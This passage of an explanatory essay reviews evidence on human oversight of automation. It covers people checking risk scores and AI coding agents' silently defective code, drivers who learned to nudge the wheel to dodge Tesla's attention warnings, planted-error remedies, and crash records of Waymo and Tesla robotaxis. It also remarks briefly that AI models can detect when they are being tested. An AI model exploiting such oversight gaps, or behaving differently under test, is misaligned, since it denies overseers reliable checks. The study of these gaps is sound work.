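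Each estimate earned one minus the square of its distance from the outcome, so an estimate of 50% earned 0.75 whatever the defendant did. Participants who judged defendants averaged 0.768, and the risk score averaged 0.803. About 32% of the defendants broke the terms of their release, so a person who ignored the profiles and answered 30% every time would have earned about 0.78, more than the average participant. The risk score was not very accurate either. Given one defendant who broke the terms and one who didn't, it would rate the first as riskier about 66% of the time, which is typical of the scores courts use.

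Seeing the score improved people's estimates in every version except the one that revealed outcomes. But participants couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's in any version, and they didn't rely on the score more when it was more accurate. The option to overrule a machine is much less useful to people who can't tell when it is wrong. Participants' racial bias also persisted in every version.

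In a later experiment, Green and Chen asked 2,140 people for decisions as well as estimates. Showing people a risk score changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the court cases they became more sensitive to it, which increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In a simulated government loan programme they became more cautious and granted 8.3% less aid. Estimating a risk is an operating task, but deciding how much risk the public should bear to help a borrower is a governing decision. In the experiment, the scores made policy stricter even though nobody had chosen a stricter policy.

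Green and Chen's participants were ordinary people, not officials. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both groups in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants received a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 citizens, which suggests that they had no special tendency to defer to machines.

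The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no extra deference to algorithms, but also no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

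These experiments compare deference to a machine with deference to a human expert, so people could follow bad advice from both and the results would still show no automation bias. Wrongly refusing a claimant on a machine's advice does the same harm even if the officer would have trusted a consultant just as much. The results are more useful for choosing a remedy. If officers accept whatever advice fits their stereotypes, replacing the program with a human adviser won't protect the claimants most at risk.

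### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A driver supervising partial automation has a simpler job than a judge, because the aim is clear and the driver can see the mistake through the windscreen. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues, working with Volvo, tested whether these advantages are enough for drivers to catch the mistake. In three experiments, 106 people drove on a test track in a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After they had followed another vehicle for about 30 minutes, it pulled out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid.

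The researchers had explained the system's limits and told drivers that they were responsible for supervising it. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it.

These drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, so inattention in the usual sense, such as looking at a phone, can't explain this. They had learned from half an hour of smooth driving that the car handled things, despite the instructions they had heard at the start. By the time they realised that the car would do nothing this time, braking was no longer enough. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers need to understand when they must act, and that monitoring their eyes and hands can't establish whether they understand this.

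Some of the drivers may also have assumed that researchers wouldn't let them crash into anything dangerous. Drivers on public roads don't have that reassurance, so 28% isn't an estimate of how often they would fail. But the experiment shows that a camera checking where drivers look can miss the problem.

### Looks fine to me

People who check software face the same difficulty, though they have more time to think. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew the programming language Python build six small features with an AI agent. The agent wrote the code. Participants could read it, run it, change it or question the agent, and the code had to pass automatic checks before they handed it over.

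The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two tasks. In two others, the code was wrong and failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Their success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, but their confidence stayed high throughout. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

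In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but what they did was poorly suited to finding the errors. One task required code that kept a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, nor would asking the agent in general terms to check its work. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

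Participants tested something relevant to the task's requirements in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35 cases, they didn't recognize what the evidence meant.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This doesn't prove more time would have helped, since finding a defect leads to extra work fixing it. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven people in one group and six in the other. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

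A benefits office therefore can't learn much about how many errors its officers catch by checking whether they opened files, clicked through documents and signed rulings. Nor would it learn much by asking them how sure they are. It would have to compare their rulings with the right answers.

### What an hour in a laboratory leaves out

The 39% is a real-life counterpart to the invented *c* of 30% in the earlier examples, but it would be a mistake to apply it to an office. The agent's code was wrong in four tasks out of six, and an overseer who finds a fault in most of what she reads has more reason to keep looking than one who finds a fault in every fiftieth file. Most experiments need frequent errors because otherwise they would have to recruit thousands of people to detect any effect. They therefore tend to provide the least evidence about the very reliable machines that offices would most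 like to use.

Participants' motivation also differs from that of officials. Green and Chen paid $2 plus up to $2 more for accuracy, and one of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks felt low-stakes and hadn't seemed worth more effort. An official who could lose her job over a bad ruling may try harder. But she may also lose it for missing her monthly target, and an hour-long experiment can't reproduce years of that pressure.

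Like AI models, people can detect when they are being tested. After learning that one of their first three solutions had failed, one participant suspected a trap and checked more carefully. An officer opening her 400th file of the month isn't expecting a trap, so she may check less carefully than that participant did.

Short experiments can't measure the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, because that loss takes months or years. They also leave out colleagues who might spot a pattern and claimants who might appeal. Like the comparisons of experts with formulas, they need cases with an agreed right answer.

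Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, criticize research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or theory. They instead interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a shortcut that often failed in the laboratory. This gives some reason to think the experiments capture a real habit, even if they can't show how much harm it does.

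### Remedies that researchers have tested

One of the more promising remedies is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This produced the most accurate estimates in Green and Chen's experiment, for both defendants and borrowers. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it with 199 participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They also tested two other designs, which made people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. People accepted bad advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

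An office would have a better reason to dislike this remedy. If an officer must rule on each claim before seeing the program's ruling, the program saves her no time. The office could limit the requirement to refusals or to a random sample.

Evidence that it helps to explain the machine's reasoning is mixed. The 2024 review found no effect from explanations. The 2026 review found that people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it explained itself, although the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review, may explain some of the disagreement. It found that explanations were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone when participants also found out whether they had been right,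 and with worse results when they didn't.

That finding is tentative, and telling people the outcomes didn't help in Green and Chen's experiment. The difference may be that people can learn more from some outcomes than from others. Someone who misidentifies a bird learns from the correct answer. But if a defendant has a 30% risk of missing his court date and misses it, the estimate may still have been right. Benefits officers would often have even less to learn from, because nobody tells them what happened to the people they refused.

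Other researchers have tried showing people less. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm picked out the most informative parts of a language model's analysis, and participants made more accurate decisions than when they saw the same amount of analysis chosen in other ways. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) used a program that learned when to show people a risk score, which improved their estimates compared with always showing it. Both methods let another program control what the overseer sees. If that program misses the same problem as the one she is checking, she may never see the evidence she needs.

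A better display can also make people faster without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an AI agent that uses the web. With the existing display, 10 of 12 attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the existing display. With so few people, the test could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

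#### Planted errors

Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert, and an office that checks machines' rulings could plant wrong ones for the same reason. Part of the case for this is that people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for a tool among other objects. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

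Suppose a program gets 20 of every 1,000 claims wrong. To raise the share of faulty files from 2% to 10%, the office would need to add about 89 files with planted errors, which means about 9% more reading. It would also need to keep the planted rulings from reaching claimants.

There is some direct evidence that experiencing a machine's failures helps people check it more thoroughly. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the information behind the computer's advice, though still not always enough.

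Seeing a failure may help people catch silent defects only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. However, the group with the gap had only six people, and across all tasks, participants caught silent defects no more often after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, planting an error every few weeks would do almost nothing to help people catch real ones.

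The same participants fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing their results halfway through, and 51% afterward. Every participant saw the results, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of practice. Still, telling officers which planted errors they missed would take little effort, and the office always knows which errors it planted, even when it doesn't know the true outcome of a claim.

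#### Lighter workloads

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested the effect of workload in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993). Participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had been consistently reliable or consistently unreliable were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring the engines was their only task, participants caught failures efficiently in all conditions. So an officer who oversees a machine while also answering the telephone may perform much worse than a test of oversight alone would suggest.

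There is less evidence on how many files a person can check in a day. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two sets of 41 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. This was a workshop rather than a controlled test, so it can't show how accuracy would change with more time. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades.

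An office could also reduce the load by giving people part of the job instead of having them check all of it. In a benefits office, for example, the program could add up a claimant's income while an officer talks to him about his back problem. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts to people and AI in advance, and their gain over the better of the two working alone (g = 0.22) could easily have been chance. The 2026 review had more evidence and found that dividing the work was associated with better results, though this doesn't establish that the division caused them.

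## Road records of partly automated and driverless cars

In most experiments on people who check machines, researchers plant the mistakes and nobody gets hurt. Public roads are a harsher test, and researchers can compare the crashes of partly automated cars and robotaxis with those of ordinary drivers.

### Partial automation

Carmakers usually sell partial automation together with crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is close. Researchers have to separate the effects of the two to find out whether partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS (2024) reported two attempts, both on the same Nissan and BMW models. In one, its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), used insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles than Rogues without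 them. Adding Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further benefit, and BMW's system brought no statistically significant benefit.

Many insurance claims are for low-speed crashes on roads where few people use partial automation, so claims data could hide a benefit on highways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the kinds the technology might prevent, in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. Rogues with only collision warnings and emergency braking had 49% fewer.

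That difference may not be a benefit of the system, because it was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on. It was largest in the dark, and Cicchino found that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which probably explains some of the difference. In the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on how often cars crashed after leaving their lane.

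Neither study could establish whether the system was on at the time of a crash. The cars were five to 11 years old by 2024, so newer systems may do better. The studies found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". But the studies don't show that it causes crashes either.

A car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance by itself should crash less often, unless the driver uses the help to do something else. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo with partial automation, called Pilot Assist, for four weeks. They used video to measure how often the drivers ate, groomed themselves, or handled a phone or the car's controls on highways. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers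 divided the drivers into three groups.

| Share of time on distracting tasks | Without assistance, weeks 1–2 | Without assistance, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (before the updates) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B (after one update) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C (after both) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

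At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end of the month they were more distracted with it. This is consistent with a gradual loss of caution, but in the last two weeks group B used the system for only about 36 minutes and group A for about an hour. Group C used it for nearly 26 hours over the month, so its figures are much more reliable. Its members were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They drove more on highways than the others, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups' had emphasised its limits. The updates may therefore not have contributed to group C's distraction.

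IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) also describes a study of 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot checked their attention by sensing whether they were turning the wheel slightly. In about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half of these came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

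Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. Around the time of the reminders, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more than before, so the fall in escalated warnings was a misleading measure of how careful they were.

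Cameras that track the driver's eyes should detect more inattention, though many drivers in Volvo's test-track study hit an obstacle they were looking at.

The Volvo data date from 2016 to 2019, and more recent evidence comes mainly from investigations and crash counts. On 31 March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US crashes, concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise had contributed to two fatal crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal filings. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is partial automation in private cars.

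These cases show that people still trust the systems too much, but not how often. Tesla says that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) responds that crashes have been rising faster than miles driven. Federal data for the first nine months of 2026 show 950 airbag-deployment crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, compared with about 350 a year earlier. Part of the increase may be due to city driving, which is harder and rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in under a year.

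Tesla's figure may also omit some of the worst crashes. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla receives no automatic report if a crash destroys the car's communications. Even a complete count would measure the car and driver together. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on and take over when it gets into trouble, so a low crash rate wouldn't show that the car could drive safely without them, or that they are safer with FSD than without it.

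### How 1,692 reports became 64 crashes

Robotaxis have no driver whose attention can slip, but their crash records are awkward to compare with people's because the two are reported differently. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact to the federal road safety regulator, while most people don't call the police about a scratched bumper. In *Rise of the machines*, a July study by IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports and removed incidents that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported.

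| What the researchers counted, July 2021 to December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from all companies | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicate reports | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation on | 736 |
| Crashes a reasonable person would or might have reported to police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes of Waymo cars | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no driver in the car | 64 |

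The cut from 977 to 736 removed incidents in places such as parking garages, incidents while a person was driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. It also removed two reports with too little detail to judge.

The next step required more judgement. For each crash, the researchers asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police", ignoring the robotaxi's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They always counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but usually not if someone had only complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases on which they didn't. They judged that people would have reported 80 of the crashes and might have reported another 79. They included both groups, which makes the robotaxis look worse.

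Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in this period, so 64 crashes give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had an estimated rate of 4.06, based on police records and federal mileage estimates. That rate excludes freeways, where Waymo wasn't yet operating without a driver. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%.

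The result depends on the reasonable-person test, but small errors in applying the test wouldn't reverse it. Before the test, Waymo had 372 driverless crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers. Counting only the 25 crashes that a person would clearly have reported gives 0.5 per million miles, 88% fewer than human drivers. Waymo would need about 203 reportable crashes to match human drivers, so the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 they rejected. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model apply a similar test to the companies' descriptions. On nearly the same set of crashes, it judged 27% possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 22%, a difference far too small to raise Waymo's crash rate to that of human drivers.

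Waymo did much better in some cities than in others.

| Urban area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

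The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so one fewer would have made Waymo look about 48% better than human drivers. San Francisco's gap is smaller probably more because of the areas compared than because of how the cars drove. Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, but the human figure covers a much wider area, including Oakland and other places where the streets are often quieter.

Waymo also did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix than people did, which could distort the overall figure. At the human crash rate in each city, Waymo's miles would have led to about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is still 67% fewer.

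In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, which was 40% below the human rate, though the 40% difference could be due to chance. In the IIHS announcement of the study, Harkey, who had compared partial automation to heated seats, said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

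### Waymo's own count

Waymo publishes a larger and more recent comparison. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
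| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Waymo counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, rather than using the reasonable-person test, and raises the human figure to allow for crashes that people don't report. Government researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, which would make the true number about 1.47 times the recorded one. Without this correction, the expected human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The correction is reasonable but uncertain, since it comes from national data and people may report more or fewer crashes in these five cities. Waymo doesn't apply it to crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, so the reductions in those crashes don't depend on it.

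Waymo also adjusts for where its cars go within a city. This makes a big difference in San Francisco, where Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure for the whole urban area is 1.27. Even on a generous reading, the correction for unreported crashes explains less than half of that gap, and most of the rest probably comes from comparing downtown streets with suburbs. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because it compares robotaxis in heavy traffic with people driving in the same traffic. But it requires more modelling, and Waymo, which does the modelling, gains from the result. Reassuringly, the two methods agree closely overall, and Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes.

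### How many deaths to expect

The US death rate in the first half of 2026 was 1.02 per 100 million miles, according to Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. At that rate, the number of deaths over Waymo's distance would be

271.3 million × 1.02 ÷ 100 million ≈ 2.8

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) reports a rate of 1.10 for all of 2025, which gives about 3.0.

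When the expected number is this small, luck matters a lot. If fatal crashes happen independently, a fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would drive 271.3 million miles with no deaths about 5% of the time, and with at most one about 20% of the time. So one death would be weak evidence that Waymo was safer, and three would be no evidence. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that it was less deadly than human drivers.

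The national rate is also a rough standard because it includes rural roads and freeways. It counts deaths, whereas comparisons of fleets usually count the vehicles in fatal crashes, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicles. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles of city streets, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's distance. A record of none or one would therefore be fairly good evidence that Waymo was safer, but three or fewer would happen about 15% of the time even if Waymo were no safer.

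Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. Its table includes only about three crashes known to have caused a serious injury or death, which limits how many could have been fatal. A fleet with 95% fewer such crashes would normally have fewer deaths too. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they can't include kinds of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

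More driving will reduce the uncertainty fairly soon. Waymo's total mileage rose by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would double in about 16 months. By Waymo's estimate, its cars have already had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, so waiting for certainty before letting the cars drive would have led to more of these crashes.

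### Objections to the Waymo record

Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The company counts its own miles and writes its own crash descriptions. A mileage error would have to be very large to explain Waymo's lower crash rate, because its 64 crashes would match the human rate only if it had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. Federal rules also require companies to report crashes, and anyone can download Waymo's data and repeat its calculations.

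The companies' descriptions of the crashes are a bigger weakness. Jang found that the AI model classified 18% of the crashes where an airbag opened as ones where nobody would have called the police, because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that mistake by also using the airbag field on the form. But they relied on the descriptions to decide which vehicle had hit the other, and Jang's results give reason for caution there. Data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the AI model identified only seven of these, as it tended to follow the company's framing.

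Using the contact data instead, Jang still found that robotaxis and other automated cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. This ratio covers several companies and only rear-end crashes above a certain severity, and it doesn't measure how often any of the companies' cars crash per mile.

Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty, so there is nobody inside to hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had no passengers. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone. This is a good reason not to treat the 82% reduction in injuries as a measure of driving skill alone. But an empty robotaxi is no less dangerous to a pedestrian it hits, and crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%, even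 though airbags open whether or not anyone is in the seat.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most of the vehicles in the comparison. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. So newer cars explain only a little of the gap, at least on this measure, though Waymo collaborated on the study.

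Waymo is harder to compare with a good driver than with the average one. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and nobody knows how many miles they drive in that state. The average is the right baseline for a city estimating whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, if they replace average driving. A passenger who would otherwise have hired a careful professional may gain much less. No public figures are good enough to compare Waymo with taxi drivers.

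Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to judging automated cars by averages alone. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the law professor William Widen argue that safety also includes legal and ethical constraints. A driver who speeds past a school is negligent even with a perfect record, and lives saved elsewhere shouldn't excuse a fleet's dangerous behaviour in one situation. A fleet might also shift risk from passengers onto people who never chose to ride.

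Waymo's record with pedestrians and cyclists is good so far. Its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Teoh and colleagues had found a rate for cyclists 19% higher than that of human drivers, but they based it on only three crashes, and such a small sample can mislead. Good average figures for pedestrians can still hide a problem with children near schools, and they can't show whether a car in a particular crash should have been going slower. Federal investigators opened a case in 2026 after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

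An average over six years also combines many versions of the software, so it is limited evidence that the next update will be safe. Waymo tests each version before release, so its record is partly evidence of how well that testing has worked. The record is weaker evidence about conditions the cars have rarely driven in. Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

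Crash counts also miss harm that a car causes without crashing itself. The Verge reported in 2024 that driverless cars had blocked ambulances and driven into construction zones by mistake. If a patient died because an ambulance was delayed, the death wouldn't appear in a crash count. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes between other cars that swerve around a stopped robotaxi, because it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, but people probably stop in the middle of a junction less often than driverless cars do.

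A city could find out how serious this is by having ambulance and fire crews log every delay. Its government would still have to decide how many delays to accept in return for fewer injuries.

Cheap robotaxis might also add traffic, but congestion would become a nuisance long before the number of injury crashes rose. By Waymo's figures, that number would rise only if its cars drove more than five miles for every human mile they replaced.

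### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car who could intervene. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, and Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) confirms that number. The news site Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* compares this with Tesla's estimate that an average American has a minor crash every 229,000 miles, and concludes that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often.

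In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs made a similar comparison after nine crashes, using a rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. By that measure, Tesla's cars crashed about nine times as often as people.

Neither comparison works, because Tesla's raw count includes crashes that wouldn't appear in police records if a person had been driving. Waymo's raw count does too. Dagens puts it at one crash every 98,000 miles, which would make Waymo's cars about five times worse than Jacobs's human drivers, yet they turned out to be much safer once researchers removed the crashes that people wouldn't report.

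The figure of 500,000 miles is also flawed because it is based on the number of crashes rather than the number of drivers who crash. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A company's record includes each of its cars that crashes, so the human figure should include each driver who crashes. Counted this way, American drivers are in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles.

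A fairer but very rough estimate assumes that 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS study. That makes about three crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, compared with 3.48 for human drivers in Austin. With only three crashes, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from under one to about 11 per million miles. The estimate may also be too low, because the regulator raised its reporting threshold just before Tesla's service began, so a larger share of the crashes that companies still report should be serious.

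For the same reason, the raw comparison with Waymo probably makes Tesla look better than it should. For years Waymo reported trivial contacts that Tesla no longer had to report, and it still had fewer crashes per mile. At Waymo's rate, Tesla's cars would have had about eight crashes instead of 14. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 25, so it is decent but not conclusive evidence that the systems perform differently. It also suggests that putting a person in the car doesn't make up for a weaker system, although the monitors may have prevented crashes that nobody recorded.

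Crash counts give little information about who caused the crashes. For months Tesla blacked out its descriptions of its Robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. When it released them in 2026, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* found that most of the crashes were not the system's fault, though a few were worrying. Tesla first reported that a July 2025 crash caused only property damage, then changed the report five months later to say that someone had gone to hospital.

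Tesla started removing the monitors in January 2026. According to Motorhead, its driverless cars had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, or about one every 80,000 miles. That is a lower rate than with monitors aboard, but Tesla also changed its software and where it operated, so the lower rate is not evidence that removing the monitors made the cars safer. Fifteen of the 24 crashes came in August and September, which could mean that the cars drove worse in those months or that they drove more miles.

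Crash records for new models are also hard to interpret. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight crashes in two months for Tesla's Cybercab. The four in driverless service happened at about 8 km/h or less, while the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard. A passenger could learn almost nothing from a total that combines such different conditions.

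Injury crashes would be a better measure, because companies and police both tend to record them. Human drivers in Austin have 1.42 injury crashes per million miles, so they would have had nearly three over the distance Tesla's driverless cars had covered by September. Motorhead mentions at least one, which sent someone to hospital. Even if there had been none, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of the same record.

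## Field studies of officials who work with algorithms

An official's mistakes are often invisible, whereas a robotaxi that drives badly eventually has a crash that somebody reports. If a judge jails a woman who would have come back for her trial, she never gets the chance to show it. Researchers who study real officials therefore spend much of their effort working out which decisions were mistakes.

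Much of the best evidence comes from bail decisions in the United States, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home before trial. Many courts now give judges a risk score and a recommendation, which the judges can reject.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or commit a crime. A program would have released 70 of those 80, plus 10 whom the judge jailed. According to court records, 8 of the 70 missed court or committed a crime. Nobody knows what the other 10 would have done, so the program's total could be anywhere from 8 to 18, which could be better or considerably worse than the judge's 12.

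The researchers can't assume that the 10 jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores. The judge may have jailed them because of information the program didn't have, such as a threat to a witness, in which case they were probably more dangerous. Or the judge may have jailed them for an irrelevant reason, such as disliking their tattoos. Assuming either would prejudge whether judges' extra information is useful, which is what the researchers want to find out.

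This problem is milder in benefits offices. A claimant refused benefits for a bad back still has the bad back, so a careful reviewer can examine him again and decide whether the refusal was right, whereas nobody can go back and release a defendant already jailed for months before trial.

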